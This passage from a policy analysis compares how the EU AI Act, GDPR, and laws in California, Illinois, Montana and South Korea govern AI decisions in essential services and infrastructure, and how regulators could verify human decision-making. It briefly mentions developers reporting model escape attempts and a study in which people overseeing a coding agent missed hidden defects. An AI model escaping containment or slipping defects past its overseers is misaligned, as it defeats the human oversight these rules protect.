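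A regulator could read the exit report before deciding whether to allow a model's release. The report would have to include failed tests and escape attempts, and the regulator should be able to count it against the model. Developers might report more honestly if they were protected from fines. A developer that followed its plan and promptly reported an escape could avoid a fine, but anyone the model had harmed could still sue.

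A development tier should leave out approval by silence. Both the EU's rules on real-world testing and Cruz's bill use it to stop slow officials from holding up companies. With frontier models, an understaffed regulator could approve the most dangerous tests by default because they took longest to assess.

Sandboxes might be more useful to a use tier, as a way to earn exceptions to its restrictions. A hospital that wanted AI to make triage decisions could first test it on old cases, then run it alongside its nurses without acting on its choices. If the AI made fewer serious mistakes than the nurses, the regulator would have a reason to relax the ban for that task.

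## How do risk-tier laws treat AI in essential services?

A use tier would stop AI from making decisions in essential services. The EU AI Act mostly allows this if the companies and public bodies involved meet certain conditions. South Korea's AI Basic Act takes a similar approach. Under both laws, the duties that apply to a system depend on its risk tier, and the company that makes the system usually decides the tier.

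### The four levels of the AI Act

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing, pictures the rules for AI systems as a pyramid with four levels:

- **Prohibited:** nobody may sell or use the system. One example is social scoring, as when a housing office turns people away because of unrelated behaviour, such as what they post online.
- **High-risk:** companies may sell the system, and organisations may use it, if they meet set requirements. A program that recommends whether to pay somebody unemployment benefit is high-risk.
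- **Transparency risk:** people must be told that they are dealing with AI. A water company's customer chatbot would usually belong here.
- **Minimal or no risk:** the Act sets no requirements for the system. A hospital's spam filter is an example.

The Act classifies most of the AI it regulates in essential services as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain that this classification doesn't prohibit a system's use. The Act's prohibitions target particular practices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but it didn't ban AI from deciding benefit claims or controlling valves.

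Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, and the two most relevant here are point 2, on infrastructure, and point 5, on people's access to essential services. Its list of uses is exhaustive, so an unlisted use isn't high-risk under Annex III, however much harm it could cause.

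The guidelines are not binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes them as a likely benchmark for national authorities. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of one by early December, so the examples below could still change.

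### Power, water and other infrastructure

Point 2 covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the draft, an AI system in one of these sectors is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its provider, the company that develops and markets it, intends it to be a safety component.
2. Its purpose concerns the management or operation of the listed infrastructure.
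3. Its deployer, the organisation that uses it, is a critical entity, meaning that a member state has formally identified it under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

The draft introduces only the first two as conditions and adds the third later. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026) lists all three and notes that the same system falls outside the category if its operator is not designated a critical entity. Suppose two waterworks use identical AI to monitor pressure, but only the larger one is a critical entity. The smaller one's customers depend on their water just as much, yet its system would not be high-risk under point 2. A use tier that listed functions instead of companies would cover both systems.

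Under the Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission uses household gas appliances as an example. AI that makes a boiler burn gas more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

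For infrastructure, however, the European Commission's draft seems not to count a system as a safety component just because its failure could cause harm. The system would have to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, finding worn parts, triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. The draft excludes systems that only forecast, inform or optimise, such as AI that predicts imbalances on a power grid, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and cause problems with the electricity supply, but it still would not classify the system as high-risk because the link to harm isn't direct.

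The July amendment makes this position harder to defend. The European Union excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or convenience from counting as safety components, but a new Article 6(1b) still treats a system as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider of a forecasting system would struggle to rely on the exclusion if a bad forecast could black out a hospital. The Commission could answer that separate safeguards would prevent the blackout, and the draft asks assessors to consider whether a backup exists. But an operator may not learn that a backup is inadequate until the AI fails.

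Some of the draft's examples are also difficult to reconcile:

- AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdowns is high-risk. AI that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check is not, because it only enriches the operator's decision. An operator who checks an anomaly and then shuts down a line has used the system for both purposes.
- AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, although nobody needs it to manage the bridge. AI that predicts when roads need maintenance is not, partly because the road system can function without it.
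- A camera system that spots an intruder climbing a substation's fence is high-risk. Software that spots an intruder on the grid's computer network is not, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

The draft also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from point 2, on the grounds that separate treaties and laws govern nuclear matters.

### Benefits, credit, insurance and emergency calls

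Point 5 deals with decisions about individuals. The draft gives these examples of what it includes and leaves out:

| Area | High-risk | Outside point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public benefits and services** | Deciding or recommending who gets unemployment benefit, social housing or home care | Choosing which official handles a claim |
| **Credit** | Scoring a person who wants a mortgage or an ordinary loan | Scoring a company, or a person who wants a loan for a holiday |
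| **Life and health insurance** | Assessing an applicant's risk or setting the premium | Checking whether a claim is valid or how much to pay |
| **Emergencies** | Ranking emergency calls, dispatching ambulances or prioritising patients in an emergency department | Forecasting where help will be needed, unless the forecast is meant to decide where crews go |

The gap in insurance is probably the most serious for patients. The draft leaves AI that handles claims outside point 5 because the Act mentions only risk assessment and pricing, but a health insurer's refusal to pay for an operation can do more harm than a high premium. By contrast, if a public authority uses AI to decide whether somebody is entitled to the same operation, the system is high-risk.

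Point 5 is otherwise broad. The European Commission considers that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. For example, a system that monitors queued emergency calls and alerts a call-taker to one that sounds life-threatening is high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular person's claim for care is also high-risk, because its answers influence the decision.

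A benefits office therefore couldn't take its system out of the high-risk category by having an official click "approve" on every recommendation, though that might get around a ban on AI decisions.

### Who classifies a system

Providers classify their own systems, mainly by the intended purpose they state in instructions, technical documents and sales materials. A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by prohibiting a high-risk use in its terms of service if its marketing promotes that use. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't clearly exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk.

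A customer can also change a product's purpose. The Dartmouth students' proposal for a US agency didn't deal well with the case of a housing office that started ranking applicants with an ordinary chat assistant. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an organisation that repurposes a system for a high-risk use can become responsible for the provider's duties. The housing office would then have to meet requirements written for software companies. Many offices couldn't, which might deter those that know the rule from using the assistant this way.

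Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose use appears in Annex III if the system does not materially influence decisions. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, for instance by tidying the language of a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
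- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant law.

A system never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or reliability. A provider also cannot split a benefits program into several small tools and exempt each one, because the draft requires the combined system to be assessed as a whole. The European Commission would allow the exemption for software that translates claims, but not for software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because that label is a judgement about the case.

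AI that summarises documents is harder to classify. The draft exempts AI that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits, as long as the official reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves. But a busy official may read only the summaries, and if one leaves out a symptom that would have qualified the claimant, that omission in effect determines the outcome.

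A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning beforehand and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand this assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Since the July amendment, however, the database entry no longer has to include a summary of the provider's grounds. A journalist or claimant can see that a provider has claimed the exemption, but may not be able to tell whether the claim is plausible.

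### Duties and fines

A provider of a high-risk system has to:

- identify and reduce its risks throughout its life
- use suitable data for training and testing, and check for bias
- document how the system works and make it keep logs
- give deployers clear instructions
- design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it
- make it accurate, robust and secure
- run a quality management system and assess whether the product complies before selling it
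- register the system, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

Deployers must follow the instructions for the system, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, deployers must tell those people that it is in use. Before first using a system, public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must also assess how it could affect fundamental rights. Infrastructure operators don't have to do this assessment for systems under point 2.

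The AI Act's high-risk rules require that somebody be able to intervene, but not that a person approve each decision. Under these rules, a lender could let a program refuse thousands of loans a day while a supervisor watched the overall results, though data-protection law may restrict this.

Breaking most of these duties can cost a company a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a lender with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. The July amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies. Using a prohibited system carries a higher maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

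Public bodies may face no fines, because each member state decides how far its authorities can be fined. A benefits office that can't be fined has less reason than a bank to follow the rules, since its claimants also can't switch to a competitor.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the main reasons.

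The Act presumes that a system built to the standards meets the requirements they cover. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Without the rest, a provider has to work out for itself how accurate a triage system must be.

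Many existing systems will have even longer to comply. A provider that has sold at least one unit of a type and model before the start date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A credit-scoring program launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, which gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

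The exemption will probably end sooner for software that providers regularly retrain or redesign. It may last longest for old, rarely updated programs, whose makers are also the least likely to have tested them for bias.

### South Korea's two tracks

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has one set of rules for sensitive uses and another for powerful models. The first set applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields. These fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, loan decisions and eligibility for public services. Companies that offer such systems must manage the risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users and have people supervise them.

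The second set applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The government sets this threshold by decree. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, a division similar to that of a two-tier regime. Under either, a very large model that decides loans would fall under both sets of rules.

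Neither Korean track imposes the restrictions that a two-tier regime would. A developer may train its largest model on computers connected to the internet, and a bank may let AI refuse a loan. The Act also has no tier of prohibited uses. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone. Companies classify their own systems, as in the EU, though they can ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact.

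South Korea therefore shows that a legislature can cover both subjects in one statute. It has tried neither containment nor a ban on AI decisions, so it offers little evidence about whether a country could enforce either.

### Five systems under the AI Act and under a ban

The table compares the likely result under the AI Act with the result under a strict use tier.

| System | EU AI Act | Strict use tier |
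|---|---|---|
| **Grid controller** that cuts power to some districts to prevent damage | High-risk if it directly protects the grid and the operator is a critical entity | Barred. An engineer must order the cut. |
| **Benefits eligibility** program | High-risk, even if it only recommends | Barred from deciding. An official must decide the claim. |
| **Emergency-call triage** | High-risk, even if a call-taker makes the final choice | Barred from setting priorities. A person must rank the calls. |
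| **Credit scoring** for mortgages | High-risk | Barred from granting or refusing the loan. A loan officer must decide. |
| **Fraud detection** | Not high-risk when it looks for fraud in loan applications; high-risk when it flags benefit claims | Barred from stopping a payment or rejecting an application. A flag for an official to check may be allowed. |

The treatment of fraud detection is the least consistent of the five. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its rule on credit scoring, and the European Commission's draft would apply the exemption even if a lender later used the output to judge whether an applicant could repay. To the applicant, a loan refused over suspected fraud may look much like one refused over a low score. But for benefits, the draft treats a fraud flag as high-risk because it can lead an agency to delay, suspend or refuse payments.

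A strict ban that covered only final decisions might regulate AI flags and recommendations less strictly than the AI Act does. A benefits office could keep using a biased program to choose which claimants to investigate, and the ban would not require anyone to test it. A use tier would therefore also need rules for AI that influences decisions, which the EU's high-risk duties could supply.

### Narrow categories and useful systems

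Critics can fairly object that the AI Act's categories are narrow and that companies apply the rules to themselves. The categories exclude health-insurance claims, grid forecasts and waterworks not designated as critical. The provider describes the system's purpose, decides whether the exemption applies and, for uses under points 2 and 5 of Annex III, normally certifies its own compliance. Among the systems in that annex, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. Authorities can overrule a provider, but they first have to notice a system that the provider has declared exempt.

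Defenders of the Act can reply that imposing conditions on AI, rather than banning it, preserves useful systems. The draft's high-risk infrastructure systems are mostly protective, such as AI that monitors water pressure or controls a fire alarm in a data centre. A literal ban on AI decisions could disable an automatic stop that works faster than any engineer. The case is stronger for the alert for waiting emergency calls, because nobody has spoken to those callers yet. Without the AI, the dispatch centre might answer them in order of arrival, and somebody with a heart attack could wait behind somebody reporting a stolen bicycle.

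The reply is weaker for benefits and mortgages, where an official or loan officer can usually decide the case without putting anyone in immediate danger. It also depends on the conditions making high-risk systems safer, which nobody can check until companies have to meet them.

The EU could answer much of the criticism without banning anything. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses within its eight areas if they pose at least as much risk as those already listed. It could therefore propose adding health-insurance claims. It can also require outside assessment of systems under points 2 and 5 of the annex. Both changes would take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected.

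## Where does the law already require a human to decide?

The EU AI Act attaches conditions to AI in essential services but seldom requires a person to make the decision. Several other laws do, for at least some decisions. European data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people, California bars health insurers from letting software deny care, and Illinois bars software from providing therapy. All of these laws are much narrower than a use tier, and the rules for infrastructure are the weakest.

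### Decisions that no human takes part in

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It covers decisions by benefits offices and hospitals as well as banks, because the rule isn't limited to particular sectors.

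Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a "prohibition in principle" in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody complains. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than the AI Act's maximum for most breaches of its high-risk duties.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision entirely to a machine if:

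- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the person explicitly consents.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank relying on the contract exception could let a program refuse a loan and involve an employee only if the applicant objected. A government could pass a law authorising software to decide benefit claims. The exceptions are therefore widest for lenders and public authorities, which make many of the decisions a use tier is meant to cover.

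### When a score is the decision

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a rough explanation of how it calculated such scores, but kept the details as a trade secret. It also said the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

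The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the Court had treated the lender's refusal as the only decision, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation, and the lender couldn't have given a proper one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA produced the score.

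After this ruling, a lender can't always escape Article 22 by having a loan officer sign the refusal. But the Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks did. A bank whose officers often overrule the score could argue that its case is different. The Court was also concerned about a gap between separate companies, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a benefits office that runs its own software and has its own officials approve the results.

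The ruling didn't ban credit scoring. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed the scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies create them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in the same package as its changes to the AI Act. The proposal would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help lenders. Negotiators agreed on the AI changes on 7 May 2026, but the GDPR changes were still much more contested, as Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described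 the two halves of the package as having "diverged sharply". Article 22 was therefore still in force, unamended, in mid-2026.

Britain has replaced its version of the article with a new text, *Automated individual decision-making*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A use tier could borrow this definition to rule out officials approving refusals without reading them, but a regulator would still have to prove it was happening.

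Even without its exceptions, Article 22 would cover only part of a use tier. It protects individuals from automated decisions about them, so it doesn't apply when a program shuts a valve or cuts power to a district.

### Refusals reserved to a doctor

The Commission's draft guidelines leave AI that handles health-insurance claims out of the AI Act's high-risk category for insurance, but California regulates the same kind of software strictly. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which the governor approved on September 28, 2024, applies when a health plan or insurer reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do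 so, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the circumstances of the case.

The law also makes it easy to find out who is responsible. When a plan writes to a doctor to refuse a request, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional who refused it.

Insurers may still use AI to help with reviews, for instance to find the relevant test results in a long medical record. A tool that makes a determination must use the patient's own information and can't rely solely on data about groups. It must also be open to inspection, and the plan must review its performance periodically.

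The law is less clear on whether software may approve a request. The ban mentions only denying, delaying and modifying care, and the law lets a plan's ordinary staff approve treatment. But it also requires a licensed professional to make any "determination of medical necessity", which could include approvals. Allowing automated approvals would be better for patients, because they would get approvals quickly and still be protected against automated denials. However, if a tool approves simple requests at once and sends the others to a doctor, it has arguably delayed the others, which the ban forbids. An insurer would probably answer that a doctor would have had to review them anyway, within the law's usual limit of five business days, or 72 hours for urgent cases.

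California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) can fine a plan for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation of the state's health-plan law is a crime. The department checks compliance during routine surveys. According to slides it presented in July (DMHC, 2026), these follow a three-year cycle, and inspectors give the plan about 150 days' notice before reviewing files and interviewing staff. A plan could therefore break the rule for a long time before inspectors found out, unless patients complained.

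The department doesn't appear to have announced a fine under the AI rule, though it imposes large fines for other failures. DMHC's *California fines Blue Shield of California $800,000* (2026), for example, describes a fine for being slow to deal with members' complaints.

### From insurers to clinics

California has since extended this approach from insurers to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. The governor signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars these providers from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves to a licensed person, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*.

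They also may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing such a function. Without this rule, a clinic could have an unlicensed assistant follow a program's instructions, then report that a human had treated the patient.

AI may still recommend a diagnosis or treatment, but the clinic must take reasonable steps to ensure that its professionals can exercise independent judgement. AI may also send reminders, tell patients that their records have changed and help them find information. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), medical boards will have jurisdiction over doctors who break the law, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

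AB 1979 is the closest of these laws to a use tier for a whole sector. It doesn't need its own list of forbidden decisions, because other laws already determine which tasks require a licence. This also means legislators could weaken AB 1979 without amending it. If they decided that some kind of screening no longer needed a licensed professional, clinics could hand that screening to AI.

Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that the governor also signed a bill requiring human review of automated employment decisions, but vetoed two other bills on AI in health care.

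### Therapy that AI may not provide

California's laws are about who makes a decision, while Illinois also limits who may talk to the patient. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* became law on August 1, 2025. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists also may not let AI:

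- "make independent therapeutic decisions"
- interact with clients "in any form of therapeutic communication"
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- "detect emotions or mental states".

The rule on treatment plans allows AI to write the plan if a therapist reviews and approves it. The rule on detecting emotions bans the tool itself, even if a therapist would check every result. For example, it seems to forbid a therapist from using software that looks for signs of despair in a client's messages between appointments, although the software might alert the therapist to someone in danger.

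Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and keep notes, but they remain fully responsible for what it produces. Before AI helps with a session that the therapist records or transcribes, the client must receive a written explanation and give consent.

The state's professional regulator can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, based on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations. If each conversation with an unlicensed chatbot counted separately, a company could owe up to $10 million for 1,000 conversations. If the whole service counted as one violation, the most it could owe would be $10,000, a trivial amount for a large company.

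The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company with a general chatbot would probably argue that its chatbot doesn't offer therapy either, even if thousands of people regularly talk to it about their depression. The ban is therefore easier to enforce against an app that advertises itself as a therapist than against a general assistant that people use as one.

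### A duty to plan in Montana

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers AI systems that control critical infrastructure, but it doesn't require a human to decide anything. An organisation that lets a "critical" AI system control a critical infrastructure facility, wholly or in part, must "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements is also enough.

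The Act sets no deadline for considering the risks, so a waterworks could let AI run its pumps first and consider them afterwards. The Act also has no penalty clause. An AI system is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the Act never defines that term. It excludes systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or prepare for an assessment, much as the EU AI Act does.

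The original bill was stricter. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that it would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required them to test a plan each year for running the facility without the AI (Montana Legislature, 2025). Legislators removed these requirements before the bill passed. Even the original would have let AI control the facility, provided staff knew how to take over.

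The Act may also make a use tier harder to introduce. Any state or local restriction on the private use of computing for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Safe drinking water would surely qualify. But a company running a waterworks could argue that a risk policy would protect the water just as well as a ban on AI decisions, and the state would have to show why it wouldn't.

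### Official advice on industrial control systems

The most detailed official position on AI in infrastructure is a set of recommendations, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on December 3, 2025. CISA wrote it with agencies including the FBI, the US National Security Agency, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those that open a dam's gates or dose a town's water with chlorine.

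The agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. These models can invent plausible but false information, and it may be hard to work out afterwards why a model made a decision. The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". AI may be too slow for some industrial processes, and where it controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice.

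The guidance accepts many other uses. A model might predict when a generator will fail, using data that it can read but not change, while engineers decide when to repair the generator. The agencies prefer the plant to send data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection to the control network. They also advise operators to set performance and safety limits beyond which the plant returns from AI to conventional automation or manual control.

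The agencies don't object to every automatic action either. They note that some controllers already run small predictive models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Industrial plants have also long used conventional automatic safety systems, which follow fixed rules and don't learn from data. A law that barred "AI" from all safety decisions would have to define the term carefully, because the guidance's description of AI techniques includes some of these older systems.

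A human in the loop is useful only if that person could run the plant without the AI. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills and overlook safety information that the AI has missed. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

All of this advice is voluntary. A power company that let a language model operate its circuit breakers would be ignoring guidance from agencies in seven countries, but nobody could fine it for that alone.

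### Nuclear launch

The United States has relied mainly on policy to prevent AI from launching a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress included a related principle in its defence authorisation law for 2025, but as a statement of policy, not a ban with penalties.

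Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) on March 17, 2026. The bill would bar the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" and limit its use of AI for domestic surveillance and for autonomous weapons that kill. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary, justifies the nuclear ban on the grounds that the decision should remain with the commander in chief, "not machines".

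The bill's wording is narrower than that reason, because it covers carrying out a launch but not advising on one. Suppose an AI system wrongly reported that missiles were on their way and recommended an immediate response. A president with a few minutes to decide would have little chance to check the report independently. The president would still make the decision and a human would still carry it out, so the bill wouldn't forbid this use. The 2022 policy is broader and also requires a human in the actions that inform the president.

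Slotkin's bill has no penalty clause. It lets the Secretary of Defense waive the rule on autonomous weapons for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained humans doing the same job in the same conditions. It allows no waiver for nuclear weapons. Before a Senate committee took up the annual defence bill for 2027, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her text to be part of it (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

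### Which form could cover a whole sector?

Article 22 mainly forbids making decisions without a person involved, California's laws require a qualified person to make certain decisions, and Illinois bans some uses of AI altogether. The table applies each approach to two decisions that a use tier would cover.

| Form of rule | AI refuses a benefit claim | AI shuts a valve at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
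| **Ban on solely automated decisions**, as in the GDPR | Barred, unless a law authorises it or another exception applies | Not covered, because it isn't a decision about a person |
| **Decision reserved to a qualified person**, as in California | Barred. A qualified official must refuse the claim. | Barred if the law reserves the task to a qualified operator |
| **Ban on AI performing the service**, as in Illinois | Barred, and AI couldn't discuss the claim with the claimant either | Barred, perhaps even in an emergency |
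| **Duty to plan**, as in Montana | Allowed, if the office writes a policy | Allowed, if the waterworks writes a policy |
| **Ban on carrying out the act**, as in the AI Guardrails Act | Barred from issuing the refusal but free to recommend it | Barred from shutting the valve but free to recommend it |

Reserving decisions for a qualified person is probably the best basis for a use tier. If a rule only requires some human involvement, an employer could give the job to anyone, including an untrained temporary worker with too many cases to review properly. California's rule for insurers specifies the qualifications the person needs and the evidence they must consider. It also allows AI to help, which a ban on the tool would not.

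This form is easiest to extend where a licensing system already exists. In the United States, the people who operate a nuclear reactor's controls need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so Congress could use much the same wording as AB 1979 to bar AI from independently doing their work. Benefits officials and loan officers usually have no equivalent licence, so a use tier would have to define the role, perhaps as a trained employee who has read the file and can approve the claim on their own authority.

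Infrastructure also needs an exception for automatic stops that act faster than any engineer can. A law could let automatic systems shut equipment down to prevent damage, but require a qualified operator to restart it, change its safety limits or switch off its protection.

A narrower ban like California's, which covers only refusals, could reduce the burden on staff. If a benefits office received 1,000 claims and software could safely approve 700, officials would need to decide only the other 300. A wrong approval would cost public money but wouldn't leave somebody unable to pay the rent. This approach is harder to apply to a waterworks, where opening a valve might flood a street and closing it might leave firefighters without water.

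## How could a regulator tell whether AI made the decision?

A law can reserve decisions for a qualified person, but a regulator then has to find out whether that person or the AI made them. When AI controls equipment, an inspector can check what the software can operate. But when an official signs a refusal that a program recommended, the record looks the same whether the official studied the case or signed without reading it.

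### Three rules at a waterworks

Suppose a water utility uses AI in four ways. One program forecasts tomorrow's demand. Another recommends how much chlorine to add, and an operator confirms the dose. At a smaller plant, AI sets the dose itself. At another plant, a conventional controller sets the dose by fixed rules, but AI wrote the controller's code.

A legislature could ban AI from the utility altogether, ban only decisions made by AI (a strict use tier), or require human review of AI output (a milder use tier).

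| Use of AI | No AI | No AI decision | No decision without human review | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts demand** | Barred | Allowed if staff decide how to run the pumps | Allowed if staff see the forecast before anything acts on it | Whether the forecast goes to a screen or straight to the pumps |
| **Recommends a dose that an operator confirms** | Barred | Allowed if the operator really decides | Allowed if the operator examines the dose and can reject it | How long operators take, what they change, and whether they catch planted errors |
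| **Sets the dose** | Barred | Barred | Barred | Whether the AI can send commands to the dosing pump |
| **Wrote the controller's code** | Barred if the ban covers tools used to build equipment | Probably allowed, because no AI is running | Allowed once an engineer has reviewed the code | Development records, and how the controller behaves in tests |

The total ban looks easiest to enforce, since an inspector would only have to find AI, not judge what it did. But the legislature would have to define when a statistical formula for predicting demand counts as AI. The ban would also prohibit AI forecasts that are only displayed on a screen.

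Under a ban on AI decisions, a water utility can legally use AI to forecast demand as long as staff choose what to do with the forecast. If the utility connects the forecast to the pumps, so that a low forecast automatically leaves a tank half empty overnight, the AI is making the decision, and an inspector can trace that connection.

Automatic dosing is the easiest breach to detect. To change the dose, the AI needs permission to send commands to the pump, and an inspector can ask to see which accounts have that permission. The inspector could also disconnect the AI during a supervised test and see whether anything else adjusts the dose. If the plant only sends data out, as CISA and its partners prefer in their guidance, the AI can't change the dose unless a person enters the new one.

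AI-written code is harder to classify. No AI is running when the dose changes, but an AI chose the rule in advance, such as raising the dose by a tenth whenever the chlorine reading falls below a set level. An inspector usually can't tell from finished code who wrote it, and an engineer who reviews the code may catch few of its defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in the results but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

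Testing the controller itself would be more useful. An inspector could feed it false readings, for instance from a sensor stuck at zero, and see whether it keeps adding chlorine. This test works whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so a use tier could reasonably require it for every controller.

The recommended dose is the hardest of the four. Suppose the program recommends 1.2 milligrams per litre and the operator confirms it four seconds later. The operator may have just compared the figure with the latest readings, or may have confirmed every recommendation for a year without looking. The log is the same in both cases, although the dose is legal in the first and arguably not in the second.

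### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

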